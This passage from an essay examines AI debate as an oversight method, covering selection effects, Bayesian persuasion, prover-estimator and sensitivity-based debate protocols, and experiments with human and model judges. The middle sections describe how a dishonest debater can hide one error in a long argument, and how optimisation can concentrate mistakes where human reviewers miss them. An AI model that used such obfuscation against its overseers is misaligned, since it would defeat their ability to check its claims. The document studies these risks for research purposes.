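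Some evidence suggests that dependence matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which optimising hard for a small reward model's score eventually made the results worse by the true standard. Independent errors with light tails should not cause this. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the explanation because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they acknowledge that the earlier reward models may have had heavier tails.

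### When one side searches harder

In the model, the true side did well when both sides chose their most compelling argument from the same number of candidates. In real disputes, one side often has more to choose from. A company defending a profitable practice can hire people to write hundreds of arguments and test them on focus groups, while its critics have only the few they can think of. Someone who asks a language model for the strongest case for one conclusion creates the same imbalance without meaning to. So does a person who reasons alone and mainly looks for support for what she already thinks, as Mercier and Sperber say people do.

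*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution as roughly (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. So if the true side considers 10 arguments and the false side considers 1,000, the true side's arguments must average about 1.7 standard deviations more persuasive for the expected persuasiveness of its best argument to match that of its opponent's.

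In the example with *s* = 2, a standard deviation of persuasiveness is 2.24 units, so the head start is about 3.8 units. If this came entirely from quality, an average argument for the truth would have to be better than all but about one in 14,000 arguments for the falsehood. With no head start, each of the 1,010 arguments is equally likely to be the most persuasive, so the true side wins 1% of the time. The true side wins about 4% of the time with a one-unit advantage in quality, compared with 71% in the earlier example, where each side used the best of 10 arguments.

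The false side can gain this advantage just by searching harder, without heavy tails, a negative relation between quality and appeal, or any dishonesty. The remedy is to search equally hard for both sides, though the numbers of arguments need not match exactly because returns to search diminish. Searching 1,000 arguments instead of 10 raises the expected appeal of the best one by 1.7 standard deviations, but searching 100,000 instead of 1,000 raises it by only about 1.1. A poorly funded side therefore gains most from its first few dozen arguments.

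A judge who knows that an argument is the best of 1,000 could also make allowances by comparing it with what anyone would expect from the best of 1,000. But she can't tell from the argument itself how many alternatives were rejected. In moral questions the imbalance may also be hard to see, because some of those with most at stake, such as animals and people not yet born, can't make arguments. Other people have to search for arguments on their behalf, and they have less reason to search hard than someone whose own income or comfort is at stake.

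### How a selective prosecutor can steer a rational judge

Even a judge who never mistakes persuasiveness for quality can decide badly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with an example about a prosecutor.

A prosecutor and a judge both know that thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. He cannot lie or hide results, but he chooses how to investigate, including which tests to run and what to ask witnesses. The judge knows what he chose and why.

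With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, among 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees such a result, she correctly concludes that the chance of guilt is 50%, and she convicts (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she sides with the prosecutor when she is indifferent). She acquits the other 40 defendants, who are certainly innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

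Her beliefs are right on average. She assigns a 50% chance of guilt to 60 defendants and a 0% chance to the other 40, which averages to 30%, the true rate. Bayes's theorem requires this average whatever investigation the prosecutor picks. But it puts no other limit on how her beliefs are distributed, and her decision changes only at 50%. Lowering her estimate from 30% to zero doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because she would have acquitted anyway. By making her certain that 40 defendants are innocent, he can raise her estimate for the other 60 to 50%, which is just enough for her to convict.

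The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. After the investigation, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is also 70. Lauwers and Van Cayseele point out in *Who is afraid of Bayesian persuasion?* that the 30 innocent people she convicts bear the harm of the scheme and are absent from the model.

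A judge who dreads convicting the innocent might convict only when she is at least 90% sure. The prosecutor could still get about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, three of them wrongful. That is far fewer than 30 wrongful convictions, but he still benefits from persuasion. Robertson finds that this is true even when the judge is extremely averse to the loss from a wrongful conviction, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate her aversion.

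The same thing could happen to an ethics panel. Suppose that a supermarket's panel thinks there is a 30% chance that hens fare well in a new type of cage, and will approve the cage if that chance rises to at least 50%. The manufacturer proposes a welfare test that every good cage would pass, but so would three in seven bad ones. A pass raises the panel's estimate to exactly 50%, so the panel has a 60% chance of approving the cage, even though it understands the test perfectly and nobody has offered a false premise or a bad inference. The panel would be better protected if it reported "50% likely to be acceptable" and left the question open, and better still if it chose the test itself.

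The example assumes that the prosecutor must report whatever he finds, but Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if he publicly chooses how much to learn, sees the results in private, and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who investigates in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport the results. In equilibrium, the receiver (here, the judge) is as sceptical as possible about the sender's claims and learns everything the sender discovered. But the receiver cannot use this scepticism to learn what the sender chose not to investigate.

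### When competing parties reveal the truth

An obvious response is to let the defence investigate as well. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In the paper's model, the decision-maker can verify the information the parties provide.

Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and what the parties want, because she can then treat silence as bad news. Suppose sellers can prove how good their products are, and a buyer assumes the worst of any seller who doesn't. The best seller will provide proof, which gives the next best a reason to do so, and so on until only the worst stays silent. An ethics committee could likewise ask why a company has said nothing about how its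 animals die.

If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between the parties is not generally enough. But Milgrom and Roberts find that it can reduce or even eliminate her need for knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if she is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

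*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives a simple version of the condition about opposed interests. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. This is the best case for two-sided debate. In a trial, the defence will try to prove that an innocent defendant is innocent, and the prosecutor will try to prove that a guilty one is guilty. The condition also explains why the tobacco advertisement that left out lung cancer would do less harm if a doctor's reply appeared beside it.

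Competition can also reduce how much people learn. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can let customers find out whether its drug works well for them, or reveal nothing.

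If both companies stay silent, they split the customers who always buy, and each sells to 25% of the market. If only one reveals, it sells to the 20% of all customers for whom its drug works well, and its rival sells to the rest of those who always buy, who make up 40% of the market. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the two companies colluded, they would both reveal everything, because each would then sell to 34% of the market instead of 25%.

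The result reverses if each company can also test its rival's drug, because each then wants to expose the other's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica find more generally that competition cannot reduce the information revealed, whatever the parties want, if each party could reveal on its own as much as all of them could together. In moral deliberation, this is a reason to let advocates attack each other's cases as well as present their own. Two charities that describe only their own work may both keep quiet about their failures, but each would gladly investigate the other's.

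These results assume a very capable audience. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, no party can drown out another by sending many useless messages, because the receiver can process everything at no cost. Other economists have relaxed similar assumptions:

- Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2013), in *Hypertargeting, Limited Attention, and Privacy*, model firms and campaigns that choose what to tell each person, knowing that the audience has limited attention. How this affects people's welfare depends partly on how wary they are and how intense the competition is.
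- Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, study consumers who fail to infer bad news from silence. Competition between firms does not always protect them.
- Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that if disclosing verifiable information is costly, an extra sender can leave the receiver worse off. Each sender has less reason to pay for disclosure when others may do it.

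All these models of disclosure concern information that someone can verify, at least in part, which creates a deeper difficulty for moral questions. A welfare group can prove that hens in a certain cage break their bones, but it cannot prove in the same way that a hen's pain matters as much as a person's. Competition should therefore help with facts and consistency, but on basic premises both parties may disclose everything they have and still leave the judge to rely on what seems plausible to her.

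### Which assumptions are doubtful for moral arguments

Quality and appeal are probably not independent, and the correlation between them could be positive or negative. In the earlier example, careful arguments lost appeal, but a vivid description of a slaughterhouse may persuade people because it shows them something relevant that they had overlooked. If the correlation were +0.5, the most persuasive of 100 arguments would have an expected quality of about 1.9 instead of 1.1. Predicting the effect of selection in a real case would require knowing the sign of this correlation among the arguments that people actually produce. The sign may differ between, say, philosophy journals and advertising.

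A judge may also find an argument appealing because of its conclusion. Slaveholders would have found almost any argument for slavery more appealing than almost any argument against it. Suppose that the true side's arguments are better by 1 on average, but the judge's sympathies add 2 to every argument for the false side. The false side then has a net advantage of 1, and the earlier percentages apply in reverse. The false side wins 62% of the time with one argument each, 71% with the best of 10 and 78% with the best of 100. Searching equally hard for both sides thus magnifies whichever advantage is larger, even if it comes from prejudice. I think this is the most worrying case for moral deliberation, because a group with a shared prejudice may become more likely to get the answer wrong by searching diligently and fairly.

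The model also treats each argument as an independent draw, but a hundred arguments from one committee or one language model may be variations on a few ideas, in which case the list behaves like a shorter one. This limits how much selection can exaggerate appeal, but it also lowers the chance of finding an excellent argument, and selection can't supply the right consideration if nobody has thought of it.

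A single scale of quality is harder to defend. The two arguments about Theresa appeal to different considerations. One might have the more plausible premise and the other the more rigorous reasoning, and each might be right about something that matters. If Mill is correct that conflicting opinions usually each contain part of the truth, then ranking the arguments from best to worst misdescribes them, and so does comparing the *Q* of each side's best argument. Some philosophers also think that certain values cannot be compared, in which case there may be no fact about which argument is better.

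*Q* also differs from truth, since even an excellent argument from plausible premises can have a false conclusion. The heavy-tailed result still holds if we replace the scale with a division into sound and unsound arguments, because the chance that the winner is sound falls back to the share of sound arguments on the list. But a judge in a moral dispute seldom knows that share. Without a ground truth, she also can't learn from past arguments whether to divide by five, two or fifty.

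However, she may be able to check each argument step by step and reject those with mistakes. That would give her some evidence about *Q* that doesn't come through *P*. How much this helps depends on how well she can find the mistakes.

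## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A judge can check every step of a short argument herself. The inventors of AI debate hoped that an opponent's help would let her handle arguments too long to read. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 article on the theory of debate, illustrates this with Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. He gave himself enormous power by placing a few key phrases in those laws, and the legislators who passed them did not notice. If a rival drafter of equal skill had pointed to the key phrase, a legislator could have judged it without studying the whole bill.

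An opponent can help only if he can find the phrase that contains the error. Sometimes even an expert opponent who knows that an argument contains an error cannot say where it is.

### Physics debates with human players

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 on ways for people to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported the next stage in 2020. People who knew physics played the part of the AI systems and argued for opposing answers to tricky physics problems before judges who knew little physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

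When debaters could write whatever they liked, a dishonest one could dodge criticism or steer attention away from his weak points. The researchers therefore made each debater set out separate claims, and the debate narrowed to one claim at a time until the judge could decide it. A debater lost a few points each time he chose which claim to pursue. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was could win the points back by exposing it, but a dishonest one would keep losing points without finding a mistake.

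Another trick was ambiguity. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Barnes described a question about what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt. One debater sometimes used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone and sometimes to mean the ice plus an air bubble inside it. A judge who saw only one part of the debate could not notice the switch.

The researchers addressed this with cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which meaning has since become convenient, so it has to commit to one or risk contradicting itself. Nobody can copy a human debater, so one substitute was a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement.

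Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, but Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater often doesn't need to. He can build a long argument for the wrong answer, make every step clear, and defend each one consistently. One step is false, but neither he nor his opponent knows which. Questioning a copy of him doesn't expose it, because the copy doesn't know either.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including the icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They drew each argument as a tree, in which the answers to smaller questions together implied the answer to a larger one. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without checking every point.

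Honest arguments can look much like arguments whose flaw nobody can find. Two honest argument trees had around 30 points each when they were less than half complete. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the ends of the branches, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even someone who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that all of them are right.

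An expert may well know the answer without being able to prove it to a layperson, for example because she has solved hundreds of similar problems and has a reliable sense of which approach works. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write down a checkable argument for that level of confidence.

Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can do this. The team had written a number of such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone who practised could probably get good at writing them.

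### How to hide one error

The standard example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them, but nobody knows a feasible way to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no factors. He picks a number *X* and makes two claims, that there is no factor below *X* and that there is none above it. His opponent knows that at least one claim is false. But if she could reliably tell which one, and keep doing so as he divided the range further, she could factor the number.

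She can present the test and a proof that it works. He can reply that her proof must contain a mistake, though he can't find it either. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because she could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. In a physics problem, she may have no such explanation.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim *F*. The debater chooses a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is false, the first assertion is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, because *F* is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and someone who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which. The debater can then defend each assertion in a similar way with a new statement. After ten rounds he has 1,024 assertions, exactly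 one of which is false.

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, exactly one is wrong, and nobody knows which. Each step is 95% likely to be right, so a judge who checks one at random will probably find no error. The honest critic can say only that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about an argument with no errors.

Suppose the judge initially thinks a twenty-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error. If she checks one step and finds it correct, her confidence that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to about 51%. It should reach 67% after ten correct steps and 95% after nineteen. She therefore has to check nearly every step to become confident, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

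Selection can make errors even harder to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI systems do research, optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A debater who writes many arguments and keeps the ones that survive criticism would concentrate his errors in the same way, even if he never meant to hide anything.

### Prover-estimator debate

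Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the critic doesn't have to find the error. They call the debaters Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is. Alice gets a small reward if his estimate favours her answer.
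2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for combinations of them. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference, and Bob loses them. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points to him.
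5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. After the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim. Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's estimate was from the human's answer, and in which direction.

Suppose Bob first gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, Alice says this is too low, and his probabilities for the subclaims then imply an 80% chance. Alice gains half a point, multiplied by the stakes for that round.

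Now suppose Alice presents the 20-step argument with one hidden error. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 5% chance of being the false one. This fits his earlier estimate that the argument fails, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then has to pick a step. If she says Bob's 95% confidence in that step is too low, she gains 0.05 points the 19 times in 20 that the step is true and loses 0.95 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know something about where the error is.

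Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that against any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who wins on average with computational effort comparable to hers. The proof gives no practical way to build this Bob, because its construction uses the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training produces him. Bob's task also grows quickly with the number of subclaims at each level, because 20 subclaims can be true or false in more than a million combinations. The theorem is therefore most useful when each claim breaks into only a few subclaims.

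A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. Suppose all 20 of Alice's steps are true, and Bob again says that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only five percentage points on any one step. Alice can correct him on any step, but she gains only 0.05 points before any change in the stakes.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be *stable*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. In the 20-step chain, a 5% chance of error at each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so *ρ* is 20. If an argument is *ρ*-stable, the stakes can be multiplied by *ρ* each round, so that Alice gains more when she finally catches Bob than he gained in all the earlier rounds.

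An honest Alice can then beat any Bob if she can find one stable way to break the claim into subclaims and knows the answers to them. If she can find only unstable ways, she loses even when she is right. A dishonest Alice loses on average whether or not her argument is stable, so the stability condition makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

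Even an honest Alice may win by very little. The theorem guarantees her an average payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds after the initial estimate, not counting the human's verdict. If *ρ* is 4 and there are three such rounds, this minimum is 1/256 of a point, which gives developers only a weak signal to train on.

### Rejecting oversensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of her argument, and they debate that one next.

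Suppose both debaters agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of the papers qualify. If no more than half do, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counted. Bob therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a false claim if he checks one of the papers she counted at random, even if he doesn't know which are bad.

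If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 qualify, a single mistake would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him object that the argument is oversensitive without checking any of them. Li and colleagues consider this rule natural when each step relies on fuzzy human judgment.

The general measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1 and the total weight is as small as possible. That total is the fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*, and it equals the *ρ* in the stability condition. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong form a sensitive block.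 They weigh at least 1 out of a total of *ρ*, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

If Alice's conclusion requires all 20 steps, each step alone is a sensitive block and needs a weight of 1, so *ρ* is 20. In the example with two-thirds of the papers, *ρ* is 4.

The chance of catching Alice shrinks with each level of the argument. If the sensitivity is at most *ρ* at every level, a single debate over *d* levels exposes a false conclusion with probability at least *ρ*^(−*d*). For *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this lower bound is 1/64. About 300 debates would raise it to 99%, and each would need only one human judgment at the end. If every claim broke into 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would take nearly a million judgments.

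This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but cannot examine how they reach their answers. If the sensitivity is at least *ρ* at every level and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker must ask at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d* questions to be right with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whether the conclusion is true or false. With a *ρ* of 4 and three levels, 90% reliability requires at least 52 questions. If an argument has 20 necessary steps that each depend on 20 more, it requires at least 320 of the 400 questions at the bottom.

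This is true even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. Whatever method she uses, there is some set of steps that would change the conclusion but that she is unlikely to check. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol would need to avoid the black-box assumption, but they think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like computer code.

### Long chains and separate considerations in ethics

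Neither paper discusses moral arguments, so applying the theorems to ethics is an inference. If a moral argument needs all *q* of its steps, its sensitivity is *q*, and a protocol with a lower limit would reject it even if it were sound. Spinoza wrote his *Ethics* as geometric proofs, in which later propositions depend on long chains of earlier ones. Even if every step were right, he would lose a debate under these rules unless he could argue for his conclusions another way. Rejection would mean that his argument had not settled the question, and his conclusions might still be true. Whether a person may also reject an argument without finding its error is a separate question.

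Computers could shorten some of these chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might leave mathematical subclaims to machine-checked proofs and use debate for fuzzier ones. A computer could also check that a moral conclusion follows from its premises, so only the premises would need human judgment. An argument with 20 necessary steps but only three moral premises would then have a sensitivity of 3.

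Arguments that rest on several separate considerations should do better than chains. Suppose a committee is deciding whether surgeons must tell patients about their mistakes. Someone offers five reasons for thinking so:

- Patients need the information to choose further treatment.
- They have a right to know what happened to their bodies.
- Hospitals learn more from mistakes that surgeons admit.
- Patients would lose trust if they discovered a secret.
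- Surgeons would want to know if they were the patients.

Suppose the committee agrees that any three of the five reasons would be enough. If the case fails, at least three of them must be bad, so checking one reason at random finds a bad one at least 60% of the time. The sensitivity is only 5/3. If the case needed all five, one bad reason would make it fail, and a random check might find that reason only 20% of the time.

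However, the committee has to agree in advance that three reasons are enough, which is a moral judgment. A member who believes that patients' rights settle the matter would say that one is enough. The reasons may also overlap. If three of them come down to the claim that people resent secrecy, the committee has counted one consideration three times. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* mentions a similar weakness in existing methods such as debate, which have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

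### The mere addition argument

Some moral arguments are short enough for anyone to inspect, yet experts still disagree about them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit presented one about the value of different populations. Suppose we can measure a person's welfare, and any life with welfare above zero is worth living. World A contains 100 people with a welfare of 10. World A+ contains the same people, still at 10, plus another 100 at 4 who live elsewhere and do not affect the first group. World B contains 200 people, all at 8.

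The argument has three premises:

1. A+ is at least as good as A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living.
2. B is better than A+, since B has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality.
3. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.

It follows that B is better than A. We can repeat the argument starting from B. In each round, we double the population by adding people at 40% of the current welfare, and then put everyone at 80% of it.

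| World | People | Welfare of each person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| A+ | 200 | 10 for half, 4 for half | 1,400 |
| B (after one round) | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| After 10 rounds | 102,400 | 1.07 | about 110,000 |
| After 20 rounds | about 105 million | 0.12 | about 12 million |

If the premises hold in every round, the last world is better than A, though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

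Neither debate protocol would have much trouble with the argument's length. One round has three premises and a sensitivity of 3. Twenty rounds involve 40 comparisons, but a judge who accepts the principles behind the premises in full generality needs to check only those principles. Philosophers have examined them for decades and still disagree about which to give up, if any:

- Some reject the first premise. If average welfare is what matters, A+ is worse than A, because the average falls from 10 to 7. But on that view, adding people whose lives are miserable can improve a world where everyone else is even more miserable.
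- Others who reject the first premise think that adding a person improves the world only if her welfare is above some critical level. If the level is 5, the 100 extra people in A+ make the world worse by 100 points in total. Adding one person in agony at −50 would make it worse by only 55, so it would be better to add her than the 100 people with decent lives.
- A few philosophers reject the third premise and deny that "better than" always carries over from one comparison to the next. That makes it hard to say which world someone should choose when all three are available.
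- The second premise has fewer critics, but a person who thinks the best lives have a special value might deny that gains to the worse-off make up for the loss of those lives.
- Some philosophers accept all three premises, and with them the conclusion.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber and more than two dozen co-authors argue that implying the repugnant conclusion doesn't by itself make a theory inadequate. They disagree about which theory is right, but agree that avoiding this conclusion should no longer be the main aim of research on population ethics. If they are right, a deliberator can't treat the conclusion's repugnance as proof that one of the premises is false.

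In the physics debates, a judge might accept a false argument because nobody could tell her which step to examine, but she could have seen the mistake if someone had shown her the right step. With Parfit's argument, everyone knows which steps to examine, but careful people disagree about the same premise, so better ways of choosing which step to check wouldn't help.

The two difficulties can also occur together. Someone might accept the first round but think the second premise fails once lives become drab enough. She then has to say in which round it first fails, and any answer may seem arbitrary because neighbouring rounds look so similar. Like the physics debaters, she is confident that there is an error but can't say where.

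### What the theorems assume about human judgment

Both protocols end with a human judging a small subclaim, and in the theorems the human's answer is correct by definition. The theorems can therefore show that a conclusion fits human judgments, but not that those judgments are true. A debate about slavery judged by slaveholders may end on the question of whether a worker's freedom matters as much as his owner's. The slaveholders will say no, so the debater who said yes loses under the rules, and a debater who is honest in the theorems' sense has to defend the slaveholders' answer.

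Random mistakes are less of a problem. If each judge independently gets a question wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five will get it wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the judges share a prejudice that favors the wrong answer, adding more judges like them only makes that answer look better supported. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that biases in human evaluators can cause systematic errors when people use such methods to oversee AI systems. Experiments are needed to show how often judges pick the true answer in practice.

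In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a partial remedy. Suppose we trust human answers on all but a small fraction *ε* of questions, but don't know which answers are wrong. The rules could let Bob replace the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that would survive errors in any such set.

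The fraction of questions that human judges get wrong depends on which questions are counted. Judges might be wrong about only 1% of the moral questions people normally ask, but that 1% might all concern animals. Debates about cages for hens would nearly always end in such questions, so the judges could be wrong in almost all of those debates. Irving argues more generally that trained debaters may concentrate on strange questions where human answers are unusually unreliable.

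Wei Dai, a commenter on the article, asked Irving how anyone could check *ε* by experiment when many of the questions have no ground truth. Irving replied that in some cases larger teams with more expertise and more time could give more accurate answers. Comparing against those answers would catch many careless mistakes, but it would not reveal a moral prejudice that the experts share.

A further problem, raised in the discussion of the article, is that Bob might choose his replacements after hearing the question and use his whole allowance on it. In the debate about hens, he could overturn every human judgment about hens without exceeding 1% of all moral questions. The judges' prejudice could then no longer decide the debate, but even a good argument would fail if it relied on judgments about hens.

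## Experiments with two opposing debaters

The theorems about debate treat the judge's answers as correct. Experiments can measure how often judges pick the true answer when two debaters oppose each other, provided the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't.

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. The experimenters usually assign the right answer half the time, so if the adviser always convinced the judge, the judge would be right only half the time. In a debate between equally skilled debaters, a judge who knows nothing about the question can be right more often than that only if arguing for the right answer gives a debater some advantage.

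### Hidden texts

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave two language models a text and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge read the debate but not the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Model judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

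Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by sampling several arguments and keeping the most persuasive one. This selection did not use the right answers, yet the judges became more accurate. The selection model predicts this result when both sides search equally hard and the true side's arguments are better on average. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found a similar pattern when comparing human debaters with less skilled AI ones. Judges did better when the debaters were more skilled, but worse when a single adviser was more skilled.

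Debates about a text hidden from the judge favour the right answer, because the debater defending it can usually quote a supporting passage, which the other debater has to explain away. The judge also starts with almost no evidence, so she learns a lot from a good quotation. Debate helps less when she can read the text herself, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence for her rather than improving her judgment.

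Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

### Judges who already have a view

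Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners, which some people think never existed. In one pair, the false statement was that American policy in the 1970s focused on exploratory research into supersonic flight, and the true one was that it constrained an existing market.

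Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, each argued for one of the two statements. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither saw the other's argument until the round was over. About half the judges began with the right general view of the topic and half with the wrong one. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

Five versions of the experiment involved 507 people. Among those who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Those judges nevertheless became more confident.

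The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. But the debate group happened to start below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could also be due to chance, given the size of the groups. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people improved after a debate than that they improved because someone opposed the false side.

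Two further results are suggestive. Judges who read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as the other debate group but not significantly better than guessing. Of all the people who read a debate and answered about the same statement, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

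When language models judged the same debates, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite a significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably had most of the facts already, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them.

Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a true or false general view, but to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more attached to whichever view it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when that view was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. A single adviser had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% when the view was true and raising it from 11% to 21% when it was false. Not all models followed this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example,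 corrected some of its false views after a debate.

### Voting and discussion among judges

When Carro and colleagues combined the human judges' answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the experiment. They calculated these figures from answers they had already collected, so no group held a vote.

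Discussing the debate in small groups didn't make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading it and 62.2% of the time after discussing it. But discussion helped a great deal in the selection task, probably because a member with the right answer could prove it to the others.

Carro and colleagues studied discussion more closely with panels of three or seven language models. In each panel, a majority of one held either the true or the false general view. Some panels were made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed different models, each playing a person with a different background. In the three-judge panels of copies, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. The table shows how often minority judges changed their answers when they were right and when they were wrong.

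| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Incorrect minority gave way |
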